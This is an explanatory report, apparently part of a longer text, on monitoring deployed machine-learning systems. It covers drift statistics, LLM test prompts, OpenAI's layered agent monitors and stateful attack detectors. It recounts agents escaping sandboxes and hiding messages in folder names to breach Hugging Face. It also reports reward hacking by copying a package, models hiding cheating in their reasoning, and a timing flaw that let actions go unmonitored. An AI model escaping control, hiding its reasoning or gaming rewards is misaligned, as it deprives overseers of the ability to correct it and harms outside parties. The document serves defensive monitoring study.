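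Most findings were stable at one of the two NHS hospital trusts in the study. The other has no CUSUM results because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the researchers extracted it too late. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform. The researchers ran the programs on stored X-rays, and neither program's maker updated it during the study. The study included no known fault, so it can't establish how often the monitoring would detect one.

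Singh's simulation also used stored data, and tests on live systems remain rare, as Naveed and colleagues found in their 2026 review.

### Test martingales and confidence sequences

A monitoring program that uses a test martingale makes a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong, starting with one unit of imaginary money. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α units is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. A program that raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks.

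Suppose the claim is that a model's error rate is at most 5%, and engineers worry that it has risen to 10%. The program can double its money after every error and multiply it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, after every correct prediction. At an error rate of 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is 10% from the start, the money reaches 20 times its starting amount after about 150 predictions.

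The program takes longer to detect a fault that begins later. After 1,000 predictions at the normal error rate, it will typically have less than a ten-millionth of a unit left, and it will then need about 950 predictions to detect the same fault. CUSUM avoids this because its total can't fall below zero, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee and will eventually raise a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another solution, which is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them does. If each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. For a monitor that starts one test a day, δ = 0.05 guarantees an average of only 20 days before a false alarm, while δ = 0.001 guarantees 1,000.

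A confidence sequence applies the same mathematics to an estimate. It is a series of intervals, one after each new record. There is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals in a 95% confidence sequence contain the true value, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval gives that assurance only for one moment chosen in advance. The intervals in the sequence are wider, but staff can look at them at any time and stop when they have seen enough.

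### Harmful and harmless change

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to ignore changes that don't hurt the model. Their method tracks the model's risk, meaning its average loss, which in the simplest case is its error rate. The operator chooses a tolerance ε, the increase in risk that would be acceptable. The method then works as follows:

1. Before release, engineers measure the error rate on held-out data and calculate an upper limit U for the true rate.
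2. As correct answers arrive, the program updates L, the lower end of a confidence sequence for the live error rate.
3. It raises an alarm when L > U + ε.

In one simulation, 1,000 held-out cases put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. If a model made errors in 10% of those cases and the tolerance were 5 points, the alarm would go off once the program had strong evidence that the live error rate exceeded 17.5%. If the error rate rises by no more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is no higher than a limit the operator sets in advance.

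They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Blurred digits, digits with a zigzag drawn across them and digits moved to one side all differed from the training images, but only the moved digits consistently set off the alarm. To a person, moving the digit is arguably the least harmful of the three changes. They also tried a more general test martingale, which reacts to any change in the pattern of the data. It behaved much the same whether a slow drift was harmful or harmless.

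Larger problems show up sooner. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that for a related method, the expected delay depends inversely on how much the average loss has risen. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas is also weaker when the data keep changing, because it then tracks the average risk since monitoring began, and a new fault after a long healthy period raises that average only slowly. Restarting the test helps here too. The most serious limitation is that the method needs correct answers for at least some predictions, so if those answers take three months to arrive, the alarm can't come any earlier.

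### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

Many classifiers attach a probability to each prediction. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%, so its average probability over the live window estimates its accuracy. Suppose 80% of cases come with a probability of 95% and the rest with 60%. The estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. If the harder cases grow to half of the total, the estimate falls to 77.5%. The new estimate will be correct as long as each kind of case is as difficult as before.

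Under concept drift, the estimate can completely miss a drop in accuracy. Suppose the mix stays at 80 to 20, but thieves have learned to imitate the purchases that are easy for the model to classify, and it is now right in only 85% of those cases. True accuracy is now 80%, but the estimate is still 88%. The estimate depends only on the inputs and the fixed model, so it can't reflect a change in P(Y|X). More elaborate estimates, such as counts of disagreements between several models, have the same problem when the change doesn't affect the inputs.

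Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested how far alarms raised without ground truth correspond to real harm. They took two neural networks that classify chest X-rays and changed the networks' internal numbers in six ways that left every output the same apart from rounding. An MMD monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, and one on the outputs never did. They also altered the images, by changing brightness, blur, rotation and so on. The internal monitor flagged 97% of these 60 cases and the output monitor 52%, yet in 22 of the 60 the predicted probabilities became better calibrated.

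The internal monitor could also miss harmful shifts. Badea and colleagues directly shifted the outputs of two other networks. The four larger shifts made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The output monitor detected all four, while the internal monitor detected none.

The change in the average predicted probability best predicted how much the error in the probabilities would grow, with less than half the prediction error of a simple guess based on past changes. But it was worse than that guess at predicting the loss of AUROC, so the right signal depends on which kind of error the operator cares about. The first two networks had failed the study's quality threshold, but the later two passed it and gave the same result for the harmless internal changes. All the tests were controlled experiments on stored images.

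Operators can also pay experts to label a small sample. If accuracy on 200 random cases is 88%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but not a slight one. The sample has to match the current mix of cases. Kore and colleagues warn about a hospital that always checks 90 men and 10 women because its patients were once 90% men. If a model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, the hospital would measure an accuracy of 89%. If the proportions of men and women reversed, true accuracy would be 81%, but the hospital would still measure 89%.

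Rabanser and colleagues suggest another way to use a small number of labels. They train a second classifier to distinguish live records from reference records, then ask experts to label the records it most confidently classifies as live. If the original model does badly on those, the change is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. The method is less useful for pure concept drift, because the live records then look like the reference records.

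Prediction-powered inference combines a few expert labels with many automatic ones. A program estimates the model's error on every case, then corrects the average using how far off its estimates were on the expert-labelled cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on this idea and aims to detect harmful changes quickly while limiting false alarms. The expert labels have to be recent, because old ones would not reflect later concept drift.

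Agreement between staff and the model is a poor substitute for labels. Luis and colleagues asked clinicians to accept or reject the programs' readings of X-rays ten times over three months. At one trust, acceptance rose over time, which they see as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's answer. On a dashboard, this rise would have looked like an improvement in the program.

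### Test prompts and text embeddings for language models

These comparisons are harder with language models because users' requests vary so much and a company may update the model or the software around it at any time. Staff can distinguish changes in the requests from changes in the system by sending it the same prompts on a schedule, such as every hour, and scoring the answers. Because these prompts stay the same, a lasting fall in the scores must come from the model, the software around it or the scoring.

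Comparing the answers prompt by prompt makes the check more sensitive. Suppose a system passes 450 of 500 test prompts one week and 440 the next. Chance could easily explain a fall from 90% to 88% between two separate samples. But if 12 prompts went from pass to fail and only two went the other way, the evidence of a real change is much stronger. If both directions were equally likely, 12 or more of the 14 changes would be failures less than 1% of the time. Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so engineers should run each one several times. They should also keep the scoring method fixed, particularly if a reviewer model does the scoring, because an update to the reviewer could look like a change in the system. If the checks run every hour, they need the same protection against repeated testing as any other monitor.

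Test prompts can find only the faults that they trigger. They have to go through the same servers and software as customers' requests, or they will miss routing errors like Anthropic's in August 2025. Even if they do, they may rarely trigger the fault. When 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, only about four out of 500 single test prompts would have gone there. A later fault in Claude Code appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a test would have had to wait that long and then continue the same session to catch it.

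Engineers can use text embeddings to detect changes in what users ask. An embedding model converts each text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. A program can then compare this week's prompts with a reference set, using MMD or the distance between the two averages. But an average can hide a small new group. If 2% of the prompts to a travel chatbot are suddenly about medicine, the average moves only 2% of the way towards medical questions. It is better to group the reference prompts by topic, compare each topic's share of the reference and new prompts (PSI is enough for this), and separately count new prompts that don't fit any topic.

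Embeddings of the answers can show that a chatbot has started refusing requests or replying in the wrong language. They are much less useful for finding factual errors, since "refunds take 5 days" and "refunds take 50 days" will have similar embeddings. Harmless changes can also set off an alarm, such as a customer starting to send all its prompts in a new template. If the embedding model itself changes, the old and new embeddings are no longer comparable, and engineers have to embed the reference texts again. The experiments by Rabanser, Kore and Badea were all on images, so their detection rates may not carry over to text. An embedding alarm is a good reason to read some of the new prompts, but it is weak evidence that the answers have got worse.

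## Watching chatbots and agents at work

An agent can go beyond its task even when the requests it receives stay the same. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the break-in began with a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. They left messages for one another in Artifactory folder names and found a way to make Artifactory send requests to the internet for them. They then used several security flaws, and credentials that one agent had found online, to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, mostly to look for ways to pass the test.

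### Why a monitor has to read the trace

A drift test on the agents' inputs would have found no change, because ExploitGym is a fixed set of 898 tasks. Statistics about an agent's actions are more useful. On 19 July a security alert about unusual activity with Artifactory credentials led OpenAI to uncover the attack, but that was eight days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers. A count of requests to Artifactory also can't distinguish an agent installing a package from one leaving a message.

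Whether an agent has exceeded its task depends on how its actions relate to its instructions and permissions. Deleting a folder is correct if the user asked for it and a serious fault if the user asked for a summary of its contents. A sequence of actions can also be a violation even if each action is permitted on its own. For example, an assistant may be allowed to read a customer list and to send emails, but not to email the list to a stranger. To detect this, a monitor has to read the trace, including the original request, and know what the operator allows.

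A single trace may still show only part of the problem. In the Hugging Face incident, agents with separate tasks shared passwords and methods and divided up the work. One agent's trace might show it using a password from the message board, while another's shows where the password came from.

With chatbots, a monitor has to read the conversation to judge whether an answer met the user's need. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a method in which a reasoning model (a language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering) reads real conversations and looks for signs in users' reactions that an answer didn't help, such as asking the same question again in simpler words. The model can sometimes find a fault that the user hasn't noticed. But a user who believes a wrong answer may give no sign of a problem, and irritation at a correct refusal can look like a fault.

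### Fixed rules, activation probes and reviewer models

People can't read millions of traces, so software has to read most of them. Engineers can choose from three main kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | What it reads | Speed | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Text, commands, addresses and file names | Usually milliseconds | Almost nothing | Misses a forbidden command in a new form; flags a harmless mention of it |
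| Activation probe | The model's internal activity | As the model produces each piece of text | Very little once trained | Misses kinds of problem absent from its training examples; flags harmless work on a similar subject |
| Reviewer model | The conversation, tool calls and any written reasoning | Seconds to minutes | Can approach or exceed the cost of the session | Misunderstands what the user allowed; believes a false explanation in the trace |

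A fixed rule might stop any command that deletes files outside the project folder. Such a rule does the same thing every time, and staff can see exactly why it raised an alarm. But an agent can write the same command in many ways. OpenAI has seen its coding agents write commands in base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of letters and digits, and a rule that searches for the original command would miss these.

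Activation probes use numbers from inside the model. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the basic method. Engineers take a set of labelled texts, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a logistic regression:

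probability of a problem = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

The weights w and the constant b come from the labelled examples. If h contains 5,000 numbers, the probe takes about 5,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 100 billion parameters takes roughly 100 billion if it uses all of them. A probe therefore takes little enough computation to run on everything the model writes.

False alarms add up, though, as they do with hourly drift tests. Suppose a probe wrongly flags one harmless token in a million and an agent's session contains 100,000 tokens. If the errors were independent, about 10% of harmless sessions would contain at least one false flag. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so the errors would cluster in fewer sessions, but engineers still have to set the threshold by the false-alarm rate per session, not per token.

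Tillman and Mossing also tested a method that combines a probe with a question. The engineers add a description of the monitoring task to the text and run the probe on the activations that follow. A post about the same work, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders*, reports that this works better than either a probe or a question alone, needs few labelled examples and generalises well. However, the model has to process the extra text, so the method needs more computation than an ordinary probe.

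Many companies can't use probes themselves. As *Rogue AI agents* points out, a business that rents a closed model can see the outputs, tool calls and logs but generally not the activations, so it has to rely on the provider to monitor those. A business that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can train its own probes.

Reviewer models are the most flexible of the three because they can compare a request with a long series of actions and produce a written explanation of their conclusion. They can also require a lot of computation. If a session has 100 turns of 1,000 tokens each, reading it once means processing 100,000 tokens, while rereading the whole session after every turn means processing about 5 million. Engineers can reduce this by storing earlier computations or by giving the reviewer only the recent turns. If the reviewer sees only recent turns, however,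 a harmful action may look innocent because the instruction that forbade it came much earlier.

A reviewer can also share the weaknesses of the model it watches, especially if one company built both. Text in a trace might lead it to believe that an action was permitted, or even contain instructions aimed at the reviewer. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) therefore proposes that independent evaluators working inside AI companies check whether the monitors are trustworthy, cover every internal use, and would detect an agent that escaped the company's control.

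### OpenAI's monitoring system in 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff used. According to IT Brief UK, the company had monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months. None produced an alert at the highest severity, and about 1,000 produced moderate alerts. A model based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. It found cases that staff would probably have missed, but it couldn't stop the agents' actions because it reviewed sessions only after they ended.

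OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't confidently measure how many problems the monitor missed in ordinary traffic. The lack of alerts at the highest severity could mean that the agents did nothing that serious, or that the monitor didn't detect it.

The system also left some agents unmonitored. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language press account, reports that the company's monitors for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the company intends, such as deception or unauthorised access) were not running during the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident. Because no reviewer read those sessions, a better reviewer would not have helped.

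OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes an expanded monitoring system. The company now required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involved both tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives a numerical reward for its results.) For GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, it required monitoring whenever the model was used with tools. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something suspicious.

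OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models used to produce their outputs. This amount varied a lot between kinds of work, and the estimate predates the version of the system that OpenAI described in October.

The company published that version on 29 October in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It has four layers, which NDTV Profit and Diario TI describe as follows:

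- Layer 0 consists of activation probes. OpenAI sets them to catch as many problems as possible, at the price of more false alarms, and sends the sessions they flag to the next layer. It also sends on a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.
- Layer 1 is a reviewer model. It reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
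- Layer 2 is an investigative agent, which can read the full history and run code in a sandbox to check evidence. A security investigator looks for incidents that may need a response, while an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying.
- Layer 3 applies to sensitive work. It compares the trace with network logs, other telemetry and earlier incidents before deciding whether to alert a person.

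Each layer takes more computing per case than the one before it but has fewer cases to examine. Suppose the probes flag 10% of sessions. Layer 1 then reads those and 5% of the remaining 90%, or 14.5% of all sessions. If reading a session takes as much computing as running it, the reviewer adds 14.5% to the computing, instead of the 100% it would add by reading every session. There is no such saving for internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or for reinforcement learning of the company's most advanced models. According to NDTV Profit, both skip the probes because of the probes' sensitivity and go straight to the reviewer.

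OpenAI includes the random 5% because it is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the probes miss a problem that occurs only once, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. The chance of including at least one case rises above 50% once the problem has occurred in 14 sessions, and above 95% at 59. The sample is therefore useful for discovering recurring faults in the probes, but it is unlikely to stop a single escape.

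The sample also makes it possible to estimate the probes' detection rate. Suppose that in one month the flagged sessions contain 180 confirmed problems and the sample contains three. The sample covers a twentieth of the unflagged traffic, so the probes probably missed about 60 problems, which would make their detection rate about 75%. Because the sample contains only three problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 94%. The estimate also leaves out any problems that the later layers failed to recognise.

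For Codex and the most advanced training, Layer 1 checks a session at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. One turn can contain a long series of actions, and NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found a timing weakness in the version that ran until 21 July, which agents could use to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

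Stronger reviewer models seem to detect more cases. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases in OpenAI's tests than monitors based on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of the difference came from instructions that OpenAI had optimised for Sol. The company didn't publish the detection rates, so outsiders can't tell whether Sol found most of the cases or only a larger minority, or how many extra detections the additional computing power yields.

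OpenAI also runs a version of the system for customers who use its most capable models with tools. This version can pause a conversation but doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. According to Diario TI, it covers tool requests made through OpenAI's Responses interface but not through its Chat Completions interface. Zero-retention contracts may limit how much of the earlier session the monitor can read.

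### The Hugging Face replay and the September case

OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that this would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents before they reached external services.

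The replay is good evidence that the new monitors can recognise this attack from its records, and that the early steps were suspicious enough to raise an alarm. It also shows how much the missing coverage mattered. But it covered only one attack. Even if the replay had been a fair test on an unfamiliar incident, a single success would rule out only detection rates below 5% at the 95% confidence level.

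OpenAI said in August that it had used what it learned from investigating the incident to raise its reasoning monitor's detection rate for the kinds of behaviour involved. If the October monitors include those improvements, the replay partly tested them on a case that had helped to shape them. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the result.

A replay of one attack also can't measure the false-positive rate, since a monitor that flagged every session would have passed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to run the same monitors, with the same settings, on many harmless sessions. A replay also can't show what staff would have done with the alert. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled an Artifactory failure on 5 July didn't know that the board existed or how significant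 it was. Security staff rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one.

A live case in September is stronger evidence. During a training run, a model used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a member of staff began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models. The Tribune reports that training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October.

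Here the monitor had to detect the problem in live traffic, and a person responded, but the model reached the internet before the alert. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take more than 100 in 18 minutes, which may be enough to copy a password or publish a file. OpenAI also chose which case to describe, and readers can't tell from one success how many other escapes the monitors missed. The response is also limited at night, when only some kinds of work can trigger a page that wakes a responder.

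### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, a log might show only a successful login with a valid credential, while the agent's reasoning described the same step as "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope".

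Written reasoning can also expose cheating that produces a perfect result. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software package. The agent exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its answer and received a high reward. Its reasoning included the question of whether this was allowed, so a reviewer could have found the cheating there even though the program passed its tests.

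A model's reasoning text may not fully or accurately describe how the model reached its decision. *Monitoring monitorability* argues that, for most practical purposes, it doesn't have to. The important property is monitorability, the degree to which a reader can use the text to identify some aspect of the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. An agent might give a false motive for copying a password but still reveal in its reasoning that it intends to copy one, which is enough for an alert.

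Staff can also chart how many flags a reviewer model raises over time, much as a control chart tracks errors. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training among the company's methods. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI looked back at a training run that had contributed to the model responsible. Attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the tools had become more common during the run, as had serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents. A chart of flags for these behaviours could have given staff a warning weeks before the attack. The reviewer model and its instructions would have had to stay the same, since changing either could itself raise or lower the count.

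Lowering the model's reward after such a flag can teach the model to hide the evidence. Suppose an agent's honest attempts at a task succeed one time in ten and each success earns a reward of 1, so honest work earns 0.1 on average. Cheating always earns 1. If a monitor subtracts 1 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, open cheating earns 0 but hidden cheating still earns 1. Training makes high-reward behaviour more common, so it will favour hidden cheating if the model ever tries it. Discarding the flagged attempts has a similar effect, because the only cheating left in the training data is hidden.

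OpenAI has observed models that kept cheating but hid it in their reasoning. NDTV Profit reports that, for this reason, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags an attempt and keeps the attempt in the training data. The monitors also run separately from training, so training doesn't have to wait for investigations to finish. But open cheating still earns its full reward, so training may make it more common. OpenAI has to discourage it in other ways, such as fixing the flaw that made it possible or improving how it scores results. If the new scoring method also penalised what the reasoning says, the problem of hidden cheating would return.

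Companies can accidentally score a model's reasoning during training. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses an OpenAI report on training where this happened. It calls for practices that would reliably catch such errors before they affect several generations of models.

Reasoning can also become harder to monitor when nobody has deliberately trained a model to hide it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says was unintentional. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was substantially harder to monitor. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that in one of these tests, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make its reasoning disproportionately shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute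 also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessors', according to The Stack.

*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that, if later models decline in the same way, the company would soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misalignment. OpenAI is looking into alternatives, including activation monitoring. In its system, the reviewer would still have the tool calls, and Layer 3 the network logs. But those show an action only once the agent attempts it, whereas reasoning can reveal a plan beforehand. Probes could in principle fill part of this gap, if they can recognise plans that don't resemble their training examples.

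### Published practice at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also described systems that check all traffic with methods that need little computing, then use more intensive methods on suspicious cases. Both descriptions concern users who seek dangerous help, so they contain little about how the companies watch their own agents. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic combined probes with larger classifiers and reported using one-fortieth of the computing needed to run its most thorough classifier on everything. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) found that ordinary probes trained on short texts worked poorly on long ones, so the researchers had to design new probes. Anyone who plans to use probes on agents may face the same problem, because agents' traces can be very long.

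The two companies' studies differ on how well written reasoning reveals what a model is doing. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic put hints into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Google DeepMind's *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) used tasks that were too hard for the models to complete without writing out their steps. The models could hide their intentions only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. The results may differ because using a hint takes little reasoning. If so, reviewers that depend on written reasoning are most reliable for long, difficult attacks, and fewer attacks will fit that description as models learn to do more without writing out their steps.

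## Detecting attacks while they are under way

Outsiders who attack an AI system usually have to use it, so their requests are recorded with everyone else's. Some attacks take thousands of requests, which gives a monitor time to recognise the pattern and stop the attack, but others need only one email or web page.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Trace in live data |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for an input that the model misreads | Changes a photo slightly, again and again, until the model gives the wrong answer | Thousands of almost identical inputs |
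| Copying a model through its answers | Sends inputs to a company's model and trains a second model on the answers | A long series of inputs at unnaturally regular distances from one another |
| Poisoning data that a system learns from | Reports spam as legitimate, so that the filter learns to let it through | Many similar reports, often from new accounts, about the same few senders |
| Hiding instructions in a document | Writes a command to an agent into a web page | An action that the user's request doesn't explain, soon after the agent has read outside text |
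| Organised misuse | Spreads a criminal task over many sessions with a chatbot or agent | Related accounts that work on the same targets, and sessions that add up to something forbidden |

Adversarial examples are inputs changed so that a model misreads them. The changes can be so small that a person sees no difference in a photo. People may copy a model to avoid paying for it, or to search for adversarial examples without the owner seeing the search.

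The traces can also have innocent causes. A camera in a moving car sends a series of nearly identical pictures, and a company testing its own software may send the same prompt a thousand times.

### The harm that early detection prevents

The detection gain is the harm that live monitoring prevents compared with a later review of the same records. If H(t) is the harm that an attack has done by time t,

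detection gain = H(time of the review) − H(time of the alert + time needed to respond).

Suppose an attack consists of 20,000 queries at 10 a second. It ends after 33 minutes, long before a nightly review. A monitor that flags the attack after 200 queries does so within 20 seconds. If software then blocks the attacker, the attack stops at 1% of its queries. If a person needs 15 minutes to act, the attacker sends another 9,000 queries and reaches 46%. If harm is proportional to the number of queries, automatic blocking prevents 99% of the harm, compared with 54% when a person has to act.

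Faster detection hardly helps if the response is slow. Flagging the attack after 50 queries instead of 200 would only lower the 46% to 45%, and a person who needs 33 minutes to respond prevents nothing. A fast response also helps only against attacks that the monitor detects, so with a detection rate of 80%, automatic blocking would prevent about 79% of the harm on average.

The harm an attack does often isn't proportional to the number of queries. Someone looking for an adversarial example may have nothing useful until the last query, in which case stopping the search 46% of the way through prevents all the harm, provided the attacker can't continue from another account. Someone copying a model, however, keeps every answer received before the block. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction to email a password does all the harm in one action, so a monitor has to check that action before it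 happens.

### Stateful detection from PRADA to Blacklight

Stateful detection identifies an attack from a series of requests, none of which is suspicious alone. The detector has to store earlier requests and measure how similar each new one is to them.

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, designed such a detector for model copying. It rests on the observation that distances between ordinary images roughly follow a bell curve. A copying program creates many of its images by altering earlier ones by a set amount, so certain distances turn up far too often. PRADA checks for this separately for each customer:

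1. When a customer sends an image, the program notes the category that the model assigns to it. It then finds the most similar image in that category among those it has stored for the customer.
2. It adds the distance between the two images to a list.
3. Once the list contains more than 100 distances, the program removes extreme values and calculates W, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more closely the distances follow a bell curve.
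4. If W is below a chosen limit, the program raises an alarm.

PRADA was able to detect two attacks that tried to copy a model for recognizing handwritten digits. Detection took 120 to 140 of each attack's 1,600 queries, with no false alarms. PRADA detected another attack, which began with a long series of random images, only after 5,560 of its 10,000 queries. Immediate blocking would therefore have stopped the first two attacks within the first 9% of their queries, but the other only after 56%.

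The results were less clear on a model that recognizes traffic signs. At the limit that gave no false alarms, PRADA missed one of four attacks. A stricter limit detected that attack after 440 queries, but it also raised many false alarms when Juuti and colleagues simulated a car sending a series of pictures as it approached a sign. Without those sequences, the stricter limit raised false alarms on 0.1% of blocks of 50 queries. A harmless customer who sends 6,000 queries, or 120 blocks, would then have about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.

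*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a way to detect people who are searching for adversarial examples. The detector keeps a history of the images from each account. A neural network converts every image into 256 numbers and is trained to give similar numbers to a photo and a slightly rotated or brightened version of it. For each new image, the program calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar images in the account's history. If the average is below a limit, the program flags the account, and the service can close it. Chen and colleagues set the limit to flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order.

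In a test on small colour photos, one attack needed an average of 14,720 queries to find an adversarial example and set off 288 of the detector's flags. Another needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 flags. Both attacks set off a flag about every 51 queries, which is as often as the method allows, because it needs 50 earlier images for comparison. At the time, Google's image service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, the first attack would take about eight minutes if nobody intervened, and the first flag would come in less than two seconds.

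Even so, both attacks succeeded every time, because the experiment let the attacker carry on after each flag, as if from a new account. The detector forces the attacker to open hundreds or thousands of accounts, so its protection depends on what an account costs. The defender's costs are small. Chen and colleagues estimated that storing 100 hours of queries from a user at Google's limit would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost at most 14 cents a month.

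Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, made the comparison fast enough to check each query against those from every account:

1. The program rounds the colour values in the image to a few coarse levels, which removes very small changes.
2. It moves along the image in short, overlapping stretches and converts each stretch into a hash, a code from which nobody can easily work out the original. A photo of 32 by 32 pixels produces about 3,000 hashes.
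3. It keeps 50 of the hashes, chosen by a fixed rule, as the image's fingerprint.
4. It compares the fingerprint with those of all recent queries and flags the new query if it shares more than 25 hashes with any of them.

Two images that differ in only a few pixels have nearly identical fingerprints because most of their stretches of pixels are the same, while two unrelated photos share almost no hashes.

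In tests of five attacks on four image models, Blacklight detected every run before it could finish. Detection took an average of two to seven queries for four of the attacks and 19 to 48 for the fifth, the Boundary attack. Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless images.

Blacklight's main advantage was that it flagged more of each attack's queries. The detector by Chen and colleagues clears its history after each flag, so it flagged less than 2% of an attack's queries. In a direct comparison, attackers who kept going succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time against it, depending on the attack. Blacklight flagged at least 95% of the queries in four of the attacks and between 62% and 95% in the Boundary attack. When the service refused to answer the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Refusing single queries also makes false alarms less serious, because a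 harmless user loses one answer but keeps the account. This is one of the reasons Li and colleagues give for not closing accounts.

Attackers who know how a detector works can lower all these rates, though they often need more queries or succeed less often. If defenders loosen the definition of "similar", they detect more attacks but flag more harmless users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of such detectors.

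These detection rates are now largely out of date. In 2018, PRADA detected every copying attack that other researchers had published. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is unsuitable for several newer attacks, including one called KnockoffNets, because the distances between their queries are similar to the distances between harmless queries. An operator who relied on the 2018 figures would badly overestimate the protection.

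All three studies also tested their detectors only on image models. Similarity is weaker evidence of an attack on a chatbot, because thousands of people ask the same question and business customers send the same template all day with only a name or number changed. Two prompts can ask for the same forbidden thing in completely different words. A stateful detector for chatbots therefore has to be based on what the requests are for, as well as how similar they are.

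### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

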